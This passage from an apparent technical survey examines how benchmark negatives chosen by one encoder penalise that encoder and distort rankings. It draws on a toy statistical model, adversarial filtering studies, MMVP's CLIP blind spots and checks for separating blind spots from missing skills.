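On replaced words, DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 26 points under the usual score and by 2 under the stricter one. On average, DAC-LLM rated rewordings that kept the meaning slightly below the hard negatives. Kamath and colleagues explain that a model trained only on changes that alter the meaning can lower its training error by giving a lower score to any caption that looks altered. A test that contains only hard negatives counts this behavior as correct.

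NegCLIP, which was trained on hard negatives, beat CLIP under the stricter score on both halves of the test, so the results do not show that such training is useless. Some drop from the first score to the stricter one is unavoidable, since even random guessing loses 16.7 points. DAC-LLM lost more than CLIP only when words were replaced, not when phrases were reordered. The larger loss may be partly because substitutes such as "chestnut" and "ebony" are rarer than the words they replace.

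Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause the effect. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) uses the same test, and its fine-tuned baseline CLIP stayed within 1.3 points of the original under the stricter score.

Hard positives can also change which model scores higher. Kamath and colleagues trained one model on hard negatives alone and another on both hard negatives and hard positives. On replaced words, the first model led by 4.9 points under the usual score but trailed by 2.3 under the stricter one. The order also reversed on reordered phrases, though by much smaller margins.

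A designer can add hard positives to an existing test without replacing its negatives. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) does this for SugarCrepe by giving each photograph a second correct caption with the same meaning in different words. A person also needs to check the rewordings, because a poorly chosen synonym can make a caption wrong.

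## Measuring the penalty on the encoder that did the selecting

A test with correct labels and no shortcuts can still be unfair to the encoder that chose its negatives. Some of those negatives were chosen only because that encoder mistakenly placed them too close, and other encoders make different mistakes. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025), a report on a text encoder, warns of a similar mismatch in training, where the negatives that are hard for other models may differ from those that are hard for the model being trained.

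### A simple model of the penalty

The model below is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Two encoders, A and B, score how well each candidate fits a caption. For both encoders, the scores of negatives are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of positives are normally distributed with mean $d$ and standard deviation 1. A larger $d$ means a better encoder. A's and B's scores for the same negative have correlation $r$. An encoder gets an item right if it scores the positive above the negative.

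With a random negative, the gap between the two scores has mean $d$ and variance 2. The error rate is therefore $\Phi(-d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For $d=3$ this is 2%.

Now suppose the designer draws 100 negatives and keeps the one that A scores highest. The highest of 100 standard normal scores averages 2.51 and has a variance of 0.18. If $X$ is A's score for this negative, B's score for it is

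$$Y=rX+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is an independent standard normal variable. B's score therefore has mean $2.51r$ and variance $0.18r^2+1-r^2$, or $1-0.82r^2$. Adding the positive's variance of 1 gives B an error rate of about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d-2.51r}{\sqrt{2-0.82r^2}}\right)$$

Setting $r=1$ gives the error rate of A itself. These are the results for encoders that are all equally good, with $d=3$:

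| Correlation with A | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same as random negatives) | 2% |
| 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 18% |
| 1 (A itself) | 33% |

Some of A's extra errors are legitimate, because the selected negatives are harder. Suppose each encoder's score combines the real resemblance, which both encoders detect, with a scoring error of its own. The correlation $r$ is then the share of the variance that comes from real resemblance. When A picks a negative with a score of 2.51, on average $2.51r$ is resemblance and $2.51(1-r)$ is A's own scoring error. At $r=0.5$, real difficulty raises the error rate from 2% to 10% for any encoder with $d=3$, and A's own scoring error raises A's rate from 10% to 33%. If B is related to A and shares some of its scoring errors, $r$ is higher and the penalty partly affects B too.

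The penalty can reverse a ranking. In the next table, $r$ is 0.5, and A is the better encoder because it has $d=3$ while B has $d=2.7$. The designer always keeps the negative that A scores highest, but the pool size varies.

| Negatives in the pool | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random negative) | 98% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 67% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 79% |

With a pool of 100, A would need a $d$ of about 3.7 to match B. An encoder with that $d$ would get 99.5% right on random negatives. A designer who searches a larger collection for harder negatives also increases the penalty.

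The model shows how a penalty can arise, but real scores are not normally distributed and the correlation between two encoders varies by topic, so measuring the size of the penalty requires experiments.

### Eighteen models filtering a test for one another

Phang and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind, using adversarial filtering instead of similarity selection. They adapted AFLite, which deletes items whose answers simple classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings. Their version filters the training items as usual, and in every round the same classifiers, which never train on test items, also predict the answers to the test items. It deletes a test item if at least 75% of the predictions for it are right. It can delete any number of test items in one round, and in most cases it deleted more than half in the first.

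They repeated this on four datasets with 18 pretrained language models as the adversary, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered test.

Two copies of each model were trained separately. One was trained on a small part of the training data and supplied the embeddings for the filter. The other was trained on nearly all of the data and then tested. The tested copy played no part in the filtering, so if it did badly on items filtered with the first copy's embeddings, the likely cause was the pretrained base they shared.

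All but the weakest few models generally scored lower when the adversary was stronger. On MNLI, after filtering with the largest of the newer DeBERTa models, no model scored above 45%, compared with 33% for chance. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed far above chance.

When the adversary shared a model's base, that model dropped several places in the ranking of 18. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and none of them rose.

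The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to another when the adversary was unrelated to the models being ranked. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the strongest filters may leave items so hard that most models are close to guessing. On MNLI and SNLI, every model scored between about 35% and 45%, a range so narrow that a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

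Noise explains the general instability well, but not the results of models tested on examples that their own base encoder selected. Random rankings would have raised the weak models as well as lowered the strong ones, but none of the weak models rose.

The results on ANLI, whose writers kept the statements that fooled a particular model, support this. Phang and colleagues trained their models on MNLI and SNLI and then tested them on ANLI. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance (about 33%), and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-large, the type of model the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance. A model that found the items too hard would guess and score near chance. Phang and colleagues are cautious about this result because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries for ANLI or for AdversarialQA, a reading test they also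 examined.

Filtering also tended to keep the items that people disagreed about. Five annotators had labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item needed at least three matching labels to enter the dataset, so agreement could not fall below 60%. Average agreement fell from 88.5% on the unfiltered MNLI test to 73.2% after the strongest filter, and from 88.1% to 73.2% on SNLI. The items deleted in the first round had about 90% agreement whichever model did the filtering. Disputed items lower everybody's score, so removing the whole penalty on the adversary would not fix this problem.

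Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the study, draws a harsher conclusion about tests made entirely of one model's failures. In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls the effect on rankings a predictable artifact that has nothing to do with ability, and says that absolute scores on such a test are meaningless. Everyone makes some errors or debatable judgements, so a designer could give anyone a score of 0% by collecting only the questions that person got wrong. Similarity selection is milder because it ignores how the encoder scores the positive. In the model above, A still gets 67% right on the negatives it chose.

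All 18 models date from 2021 or earlier, and Phang and colleagues left out GPT-3 and T5, the large text generators of the time. Their results are strong evidence that the penalty exists, but not of its size for current systems.

### Tests with similarity selection are few

Hardly anyone has run the equivalent experiment with similarity selection. The results for Bongard-OpenWorld and Hard-Meta-Dataset++ do not settle the question. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 ran similar experiments, but none was designed to measure the penalty.

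The closest measurement is in *MMTEB*, a benchmark of text encoders by Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025). They wanted smaller versions of retrieval tests whose collections can hold millions of documents. In a trial, they used a single encoder, e5-large-v2, to find the documents nearest to each query, kept between 2 and 500 per query, and ranked seven encoders, including e5-large-v2, on what was left.

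A full collection contains every encoder's hardest negatives. Keeping only the documents that e5-large-v2 places nearest to the query leaves the task almost as hard for e5-large-v2 but makes it easier for the other encoders. A large penalty should therefore have lowered e5-large-v2's rank. On Natural Questions, where each question has one relevant passage, the ranking stayed the same even with a single hard negative per question. This is mild evidence against a large penalty, because an encoder that is already last can't fall and a lead can shrink considerably without changing the order.

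On TREC-COVID, a search test about the pandemic, the ranking became unstable with 100 documents or fewer. The penalty could explain this, but so could the test's large number of relevant documents, more than 500 per query. The nearest 100 may be nearly all relevant, which would leave few negatives to rank them against.

For the finished benchmark, Enevoldsen and colleagues pooled the top 250 documents from BM25, which matches keywords, and two encoders from the E5 family. The best public model on the benchmark was still another E5 model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct. Any penalty was too small to keep it out of first place, though retrieval is only one of the benchmark's ten kinds of task.

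Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, used encoders to choose questions instead of negatives. They removed questions they considered redundant from four language-model benchmarks, and repeated this with six encoders. They then compared the rankings of 66 language models on the shortened and full benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.97, where 1 means the same order.

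That sounds reassuring, but a rank correlation hardly reacts when only a few models move. For $n$ models, if model $i$ moves by $D_i$ places, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose one of the 66 models falls from first place to eleventh, and the ten models that overtake it each gain one place. The squared rank changes add up to 110, and $\rho$ is still 0.998. A penalty on the selecting encoder and one or two related models would therefore not be noticeable from $\rho$. Designers should in any case fix and disclose the encoder before evaluating any models, since otherwise they could choose the encoder that gives the ranking they prefer.

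*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) looks for a related bias in tests written by GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA models. For each writer, it compares the accuracy of models from the same family with that of all other models. The difference was near zero each time. No family came first on a test that its own model had written, but this would happen by chance 32% of the time ($0.75^4$) if the four families were equally good and nothing favoured any of them.

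A model family may be penalized even when the difference between its score and the average is near zero. A strong family should beat the average on any test, so if it only matches the average on a test whose hard negatives were chosen by one of its own models, it has lost its usual lead. To detect this penalty, a researcher has to compare the same models on tests from several different sources.

### Swapping the selectors

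The most direct way to measure the penalty is to build two versions of the test, one with negatives chosen by A and one with negatives chosen by B, and to score both encoders on both. With the earlier values ($d=3$ for A, $d=2.7$ for B, $r=0.5$ and pools of 100), the results are:

| | Negatives chosen by A | Negatives chosen by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy | 67% | 90% |
| B's accuracy | 86% | 57% |

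On the first version alone, B looks much better than A, but comparing both versions shows that each encoder does worse on its own negatives. A scores 23 points lower on its own negatives than on B's, and B scores 29 points lower on its own than on A's, so the average penalty is 26 points. This average does not depend on which encoder is better or which version is harder, because it adds one score and subtracts one score for each encoder and for each version. A is ahead in both fair comparisons, by 67% to 57% when each encoder is tested on its own negatives and by 90% to 86% when each is tested on the other's.

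If all four scores are near 80% and each version has 400 separate items, the standard error of the average penalty is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{400}}=0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. That is enough to find a penalty of five points, though not one of two or three. Selection by an encoder costs little, so a second version is cheap to make unless people have to check its negatives again.

A designer with only one selecting encoder can compare scores on selected negatives with scores on random ones. In the example, A's score falls by 31 points from random negatives to those A selected, and B's falls by 11. This is weaker evidence of a penalty, because an encoder that is bad at fine distinctions will also lose more points than others when the negatives get harder.

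### Choosing an unrelated encoder or several

Dutta and Kanungo selected their negatives with an encoder that none of their four systems used. In the model, suppose a third encoder selects the negatives and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with both A's and B's. A then gets 90% right and B 86%, which is the correct order. But if the correlation is 0.7 with A and 0.3 with B, A gets 84% and B 92%, which reverses the order. The selector can resemble the tested systems, but it should resemble all of them about equally.

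Encoders from different companies may share a pretrained base or much of their training data, so model names are a poor guide to how closely their scores correlate. A designer can measure the correlation by having the selector and each tested encoder score the same random negatives. A high correlation may be harmless, because good encoders agree partly by detecting real resemblance. The check doesn't work for a language model that returns only an answer, because there are no similarity scores to compare.

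Another remedy is to use several selectors. *WDC Products* (Peeters, Der and Bizer, 2023) does this for a benchmark of 11,715 offers from online shops, in which a system must decide whether two offers are for the same product. The hard negatives are offers for very similar products, such as two hard drives from one maker. To find them, Peeters and colleagues searched for the most similar product titles, choosing one of four similarity measures at random for each search "to reduce selection bias". Three measures compare the wording of the titles, and the fourth compares embeddings from fastText, a simple text encoder.

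Pooling shrinks the penalty and makes comparisons among the selectors fairer, but they all remain at a disadvantage against encoders that did no selecting. Suppose A and B are two of four selectors that each choose a quarter of the negatives, and every pair of encoders has a correlation of 0.5. A gets 85% right and B gets 79%, so A, the better encoder, is ahead again. But an encoder that did no selecting, with a $d$ of only 2.5, gets 82% and beats B. On random negatives, it would have scored 96% to B's 97%.

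Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries in AFLite for the same reason. They note that this would take much more computation and would still keep the items that annotators disagree about.

Whatever the selector, the published results should mark the models related to it, and the designer can give the ranking both with and without them. Leaving them out doesn't change any other model's score, but it separates the comparisons that the selection may have distorted directly from those it probably hasn't.

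### Reporting results by difficulty level

A single score on hard negatives doesn't show how a system reached it. WDC Products comes in versions where 20%, 50% or 80% of the products are corner cases. A corner case is a product with at least four other very similar products in the set. The table gives F1 scores for the medium-sized training set, tested on products that appeared in training. F1 combines the share of true matches a system finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right.

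| System | 20% corner cases | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-SupCon | 87.46 | 81.88 | 79.99 |
| RoBERTa | 83.68 | 78.58 | 72.18 |
| Ditto | 83.21 | 80.45 | 73.93 |
| HierGAT | 79.52 | 75.17 | 71.40 |
| Word co-occurrence | 58.04 | 58.07 | 52.66 |
| Magellan | 36.90 | 35.83 | 30.55 |

Peeters and colleagues write that raising the share of corner cases lowers every score without changing the ranking. That is nearly right, though RoBERTa is half a point ahead of Ditto at 20% corner cases and behind it at 50% and 80%.

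Magellan is the system most like the selectors because it also uses standard similarity measures. Its score fell about 6 points from the easiest version to the hardest, a smaller drop than for any of the four neural systems. This doesn't indicate a penalty, but Magellan's score was already low on the easiest version and had little room to fall. A penalty could already have lowered it there, because even the easiest version pairs each offer with the most similar offers for other products.

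Later researchers have found the difficulty levels useful. *BEACON* (2026) introduces another matching system and tests it on the same three levels. The system's advantage tends to shrink as corner cases become more common. The University of Mannheim's *Billiger.de Products*, a German and English successor, keeps the levels. Its designers trained six matchers for the task, and these did considerably worse on difficult product variants and on products missing from the training data. GPT-5.2, without training on the task, did best in every language combination.

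Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, explain what such a breakdown can recover. If $p(h)$ is the share of items at difficulty $h$ and $R(h)$ is a model's accuracy on them, its overall accuracy is

$$\sum_h p(h)\,R(h)$$

Suppose 80% of the items in an ordinary test are easy and 20% are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, for an overall score of 88%. On a harder version with equal numbers of each, it scores 77.5%. If we know its accuracy on the easy and hard items separately, we can weight those accuracies by the original shares and recover the 88%.

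The calculation works only if the new version's hard items are a fair sample of the old version's. If an encoder picked them because it places them too close to the positive, its accuracy on them might be 40% instead of 60%. Applying the original shares then gives 84%, which is still too low. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of change not recoverable. Reporting by difficulty therefore corrects for how many hard items a test has, but not for the selecting encoder's influence on which ones they are.

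The measure of difficulty also matters, because if a designer sorts items by the selecting encoder's similarities, every item that encoder misplaced will count as hard, even if it is easy for other systems. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues instead use the average error of many models on each item, and require those models to date from before the benchmark's designers began adding hard examples. For a test with machine-chosen negatives, the models should also be unrelated to the selecting encoder.

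## Telling an encoder's blind spot from a missing skill

An encoder can place a negative close to the positive either because the two examples share most of what matters to the task or because the encoder fails to represent the difference between them.

Suppose the concept is "a dog facing left". A dog looking almost straight at the camera, with its nose slightly to the right, is hard for anyone to reject because doing so requires judging direction precisely. People can easily reject a dog in clear profile facing right, but an encoder that loses direction will place it just as near the concept. A system can reject this second dog if it registers direction at all, so the item mainly separates systems that share the encoder's blind spot from systems that don't.

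### How MMVP looks for CLIP's blind spots

Most designers collect blind spots by accident, but Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, went looking for them. They built MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP confuses, in three steps:

1. They embedded images from ImageNet and a web collection with both CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.
2. They searched for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.
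3. They looked for a detail that CLIP had missed in each pair and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

MMVP has 150 pairs and 300 questions. Without the DINOv2 condition, many pairs would be near-duplicates with no difference to ask about. But the condition also excludes any pair that both encoders confuse, so MMVP covers only the CLIP blind spots that DINOv2 doesn't share. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) used almost the same rule, with limits of 0.9 and 0.55.

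A model receives one image at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both. The two images have different correct answers, so a model that can't tell them apart gives the same answer twice. It scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs, while random guessing scores 25% on pairs.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model in late 2023, got 38.7% of pairs right. It and Google's Gemini were the only models that beat chance. LLaVA-1.5, an open model built on CLIP, scored 24.7%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Their score on pairs must lie between 91.4% (if every mistake fell in a different pair) and 95.7% (if they always missed both questions in a pair), far above the models' scores.

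These scores can't be used to judge the models of 2026. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a newer test of visual weaknesses that does not use CLIP's confusions, shows how fast such scores can change. In three parts of the benchmark's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores between 35 and 60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 66 and 84.

### Whether the errors come from CLIP

Tong and colleagues argue that models fail on MMVP because their encoders lose visual details. When they swapped the order of the answer options, GPT-4V's score barely changed, from 38.7% to 40.3%. They take this as a sign that the vision encoder is at fault. The result shows that option order wasn't the cause, but the score would also barely change if the language model were making poor use of good visual information.

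They also sorted the questions into nine kinds of visual detail and compared CLIP's accuracy on each kind with that of five other models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both built on CLIP. It was 0.79 for Google's Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, which the paper does not list as CLIP-based, and 0.31 for GPT-4V. With only nine points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from 0.09 to 0.93, and the one for 0.31 runs from −0.45 to 0.81. These results are therefore too imprecise to show whether models built on CLIP share its weaknesses more than other models do. Some of the correlation may arise because certain kinds of detail are harder for all models.

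Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, ran a more direct test, comparing CLIP with three vision-language models that use the same CLIP encoder with its weights unchanged. So that CLIP could be tested too, they turned MMVP's questions into captions, which each system had to match to the right images within a pair.

| System | MMVP pairs right |
|---|---|
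| CLIP | 14.0% |
| Phi-3-V | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 50.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% |

The encoder must therefore have kept many details that CLIP's own similarity scores don't reflect. For each image, it produces one summary vector and 576 vectors for small patches of the image. CLIP's cosine similarity and the rule that selected MMVP's pairs use only the summary vector, but the three vision-language models use the patch vectors.

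Li, Koh and Du checked that this mattered by retraining LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector. Its score on pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7% on photographs of one object to the left or right of another.

Even the summary vector may hold more information about the difference than the similarity suggests, because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart, and a trained classifier can use that angle. "CLIP-blind" therefore means that CLIP's cosine similarity hardly reflects the difference. A model can contain the encoder that selected the examples without sharing its blind spot, so a designer can't predict which models will do badly just by checking which encoder each one uses.

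Another experiment in the same paper suggests a way to avoid some blind spots during selection. Li, Koh and Du turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces a single embedding from an image and a question. It matched 95.1% of the left/right pairs to the correct captions when given a question about the objects' positions, but none when given only an instruction to represent the image. A designer who wants negatives for a test of position could embed the images with such a question, so that their similarity depends more on position and less on general appearance.

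### What repairing the encoder achieves

CLIP-type encoders can't answer questions, so Tong and colleagues made a second test for them, MMVP-VLM. They gave MMVP's questions to GPT-4 and asked what the encoder seemed to struggle with. It named nine patterns:

- orientation and direction
- the presence of specific features
- state and condition, such as whether a flag is blowing
- quantity and count
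- position and relations between objects
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text in the image
- viewpoint and perspective

Each pattern has 15 pairs of captioned images, and an encoder must match both images in a pair to their captions. Ten CLIP-type encoders scored between 19.3% and 39.3%, where chance is 25%. The two lowest scores belong to versions of OpenAI's original CLIP, the kind of encoder used to select the pairs. We would expect this if selecting pairs with an encoder lowered its score, but those two versions were also the weakest of the ten at ordinary image classification.

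Tong and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state. But the results for single patterns are very imprecise. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.7 points, and a guesser's score has a standard error of 11 points. The average over all 135 pairs is more reliable, with a standard error of about 4 points.

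*un²CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried to repair the encoder using unCLIP, a model that generates images from CLIP embeddings. If CLIP's embedding of a dog facing left loses the direction, the generator may draw the dog facing right. They kept the generator fixed and retrained the encoder so that the generator could reproduce the original images better from its embeddings. Keeping the generator fixed also discourages the embeddings from drifting too far from those that CLIP's text encoder can match.

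| Test | Original CLIP | un²CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP-VLM | 19.3% | 32.6% |
| MMVP-VLM, orientation only | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 with this encoder | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet classification | 75.5% | 62.4% |

The repaired encoder gets 18 more of the 135 MMVP-VLM pairs right, which is good evidence that the original embedding had lost details that training can restore. But it is still only about two standard errors above chance, and on orientation it went from two correct pairs to none. It also lost 13 points on ImageNet, where ignoring details that don't affect an object's class is useful.

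LLaVA-1.5 gained ten pairs out of 150 on MMVP. That gain alone could be luck, but two earlier repairs of the same encoder, DIVA and GenHancer, raised the same baseline to 31.3% and 30.7%. Better encoding probably helps the full model, though most of its errors remain.

Copying DINOv2 has helped less, although DINOv2 places every MMVP pair far apart. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP to arrange images more like DINOv2 does, and gained 2.2 to 3.0 points on MMVP-VLM, or three to four pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar method with further training on captions and raised the score from 17.8% to 24.2%, about the level of guessing. The test requires the encoder to match each image to the right caption, so separating the two images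 isn't enough.

Using the same encoder's output differently helped more than any of these repairs. When Li, Koh and Du tested LLaVA-1.5, which uses an unmodified CLIP encoder, it scored 49.6% on MMVP-VLM, against 20.7% for CLIP. They used a different method to score the match, which may explain part of the gap.

### When a model can describe what it gets wrong

If a model describes a detail correctly but answers a question about it wrong, the encoder can't have lost the detail. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built LazyBench to look for such cases. They found image pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, wrote yes-or-no questions about the visible differences, and collected images on which GPT-4V failed. For each of the 101 images, they then added a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a request to describe the same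 detail.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, got 60.4% of the yes-or-no questions and 84.2% of the descriptions right, while GPT-4V got 28.7% and about 70%. Zhao and colleagues call this gap "laziness" and find that GPT-4o's yes-or-no score rises to 71.3% when it describes the detail first.

The yes-or-no scores exaggerate the effect. The right answer is always "no", so a model that tends to agree with the question scores badly however well it perceives the image. GPT-4V's score is also low because the images were selected using its own errors. The multiple-choice questions allow a fairer comparison because their options appear in random order. GPT-4o scored 78.2% on those, only six points below the score for its descriptions. Still, the descriptions show that many failures on images CLIP confuses have causes other than perception.

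In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on ordinary photographs. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether its internal representations of the image contained the right answer, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those representations. For example, if a model calls a red traffic light green, the probe tests whether "red" stands out from other colours in the part of the representation that covers the light.

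The probe found the right information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. But a probe can also find information by luck, so they calculated a lower limit by running it on images in which they had made the object harder to see. Write $p$ for the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, and $q$ for the same share on the degraded images. If the probe finds nothing at least as often when the information is truly missing as it does on the degraded images, the share of errors with the information present is at least

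$$1-\frac{p}{q}$$

For example, if $p$ is 16% and $q$ is 70%, the limit is 77%. The actual limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, so most errors of this kind came from poor use of visual information the models had. The share of errors with this cause may well be lower on MMVP, because its pairs were chosen for what CLIP's embedding misses.

### A text encoder that follows words instead of opinions

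Text encoders have a similar weakness. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested whether encoders place statements of the same opinion together. They had GPT-4o rewrite statements that people had written in online debates. It produced two versions of each, one that keeps the wording but reverses the opinion and one that keeps the opinion but changes the wording. An encoder is right if it places the original closer to the version that agrees with it.

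| Encoder | Rewritten statements | Natural statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 60.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 57.8% |
| BGE-large | 6.3% | 59.2% |

On natural statements, where people's own ratings decide which of two statements they prefer, all four encoders do somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. Blair and colleagues explain that people who agree also tend to use similar words, so an encoder that follows wording appears to follow opinion. In the 875 rewritten examples, wording and opinion point to opposite answers, and BGE-large nearly always follows the wording.

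Their explanation splits a cosine similarity into two parts, one from opinion and one from everything else. When embeddings have length 1, the two parts simply add up. Here is an invented example in which opinion takes up only a small part of the embedding:

| Comparison with the original | Opinion | Wording and topic | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, opposite opinion | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
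| Different words, same opinion | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The encoder does represent the opinion, but wording affects similarity more. Blair and colleagues used people's votes on a topic to learn which directions in the embedding carry opinion, then measured similarity along those directions alone. In one of their examples, this raised the similarity of the agreeing statement from 0.82 to 0.99 and lowered that of the opposing one from 0.87 to −0.74.

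For a test of opinion, BGE-large would readily find statements that sound like the original but mean the opposite, but its similarity scores don't show which statements disagree with the original. A ceiling on similarity can make the selection worse. In the example above, a ceiling of 0.85 would remove the opposing statement at 0.87, which is a valid negative, and keep the agreeing one at 0.82, which is a false negative.

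The designer also has to vary the wording of the positives. Otherwise, a model can use the shortcut of picking the less similar option, which would score about 94% on the rewritten statements when BGE-large is used to measure similarity.

### Whether a blind-spot test can be a general exam

Researchers now use MMVP as a general test. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) uses it to measure "fine-grained visual grounding", and *ESC* (2026) uses it to check whether a model attends to the image instead of relying on language.

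Telling left from right is a real skill, and a model that fails at it has a real fault, whatever the designers' reason for testing it. Ordinary tests can miss such faults. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deleted a random 75% of the visual information passed to the language model in two open systems. Accuracy on POPE, a common test of whether an object is in a picture, fell by only about 3%.

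Other encoders may also share CLIP's blind spots. Encoders from several companies did badly on MMVP-VLM, and all of them had learned by matching images with captions. A caption writer will mention a dog but seldom which way it faces. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that vision-language models do best when they can attach a word to what they see, which would leave them weak on details that captions omit. A different encoder may still have been trained on captions. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) notes that the older LLaVA-1.6 uses a CLIP-based encoder and the newer Qwen3-VL uses one based on SigLIP 2, whose predecessor, SigLIP, scored only 37% to 38% on MMVP-VLM. Three of the four text encoders that Blair and colleagues tested had the same weakness, even though none of them had been used to select the examples.

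The argument against rests on sampling, because MMVP's pairs come from the small set of images on which CLIP and DINOv2 disagree most. GPT-4V's score of 38.7% therefore doesn't estimate how often it misjudged direction or number in ordinary photographs. The mix of questions also reflects CLIP's weaknesses, so a model with different weaknesses can look better than it is. For example, if DINOv2 confuses reflections with real objects, the selection rule leaves out pairs that depend on this distinction, so a model built on DINOv2 isn't tested on it.

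Because of the sampling objection, MMVP can't support rankings across encoder families or claims about general visual ability without evidence that unrelated models find the same pairs hard. It is still useful for finding which details a CLIP-based model loses and for checking whether a new version of that model loses fewer.

### Four checks

A designer who has selected negatives with one encoder can use four checks to find out what makes them hard.

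| Check | Sign of a blind spot | Sign of a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the items with a second encoder | The negative is much farther from the positive | The negative is still among the nearest |
| Have people answer | They answer correctly at a glance | They answer correctly but need more care |
| Test unrelated models | They do almost as well as on random negatives | They lose about as much accuracy as related models |
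| Sort a sample of errors | The embedding lacks the needed detail | The detail is there, but the model misuses it |

The second encoder should be trained differently from the first, as DINOv2 is from CLIP. The designer should compare ranks, since cosines from different encoders are not comparable. If a negative is the third nearest of 5,000 for the first encoder and the 2,000th for the second, it is probably in the test because of a blind spot in the first. However, the second encoder may separate two images because of an irrelevant difference in background, and comparing ranks can't reveal a blind spot that both encoders share. For opinions, all-mpnet-base-v2 would be a poor check on BGE-large, since both place similarly worded texts close together.

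If people easily reject a negative, it is neither a false negative nor hard for everyone. This alone can't distinguish a blind spot from a missing skill, because people also find many good tests of skill easy. It is most informative when combined with a second encoder. A negative that people reject at once and the second encoder places far away probably reflects a blind spot in the first encoder.

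**Transfer to unrelated models** is the most direct evidence. Suppose harder negatives lower the accuracy of models related to the selecting encoder from 90% to 50%. If unrelated models of similar ability fall from 90% to 60%, three-quarters of the added difficulty has transferred, and the test mostly measures something general. If they fall only to 85%, an eighth has transferred. The comparison should include at least one model whose encoder was not trained on captions.

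**Sorting errors** shows why a particular model fails. The designer draws about 100 wrong answers at random, removes any with a faulty label, and asks the model to describe the relevant detail in each of the rest, as in LazyBench. A correct description means that the model had the information. A wrong one doesn't establish a blind spot, because the model may have failed to use what the encoder supplied. For open models, a probe can help. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the output of the vision encoder, on the layer that connects it to the language model, and on the language model's own output. If a probe finds the detail in the encoder's output but not in the connecting layer, that layer lost it. If blind spots account for 70% of 100 errors, the 95% interval is about 61% to 79%, which is precise enough to tell that they cause most of the failures.
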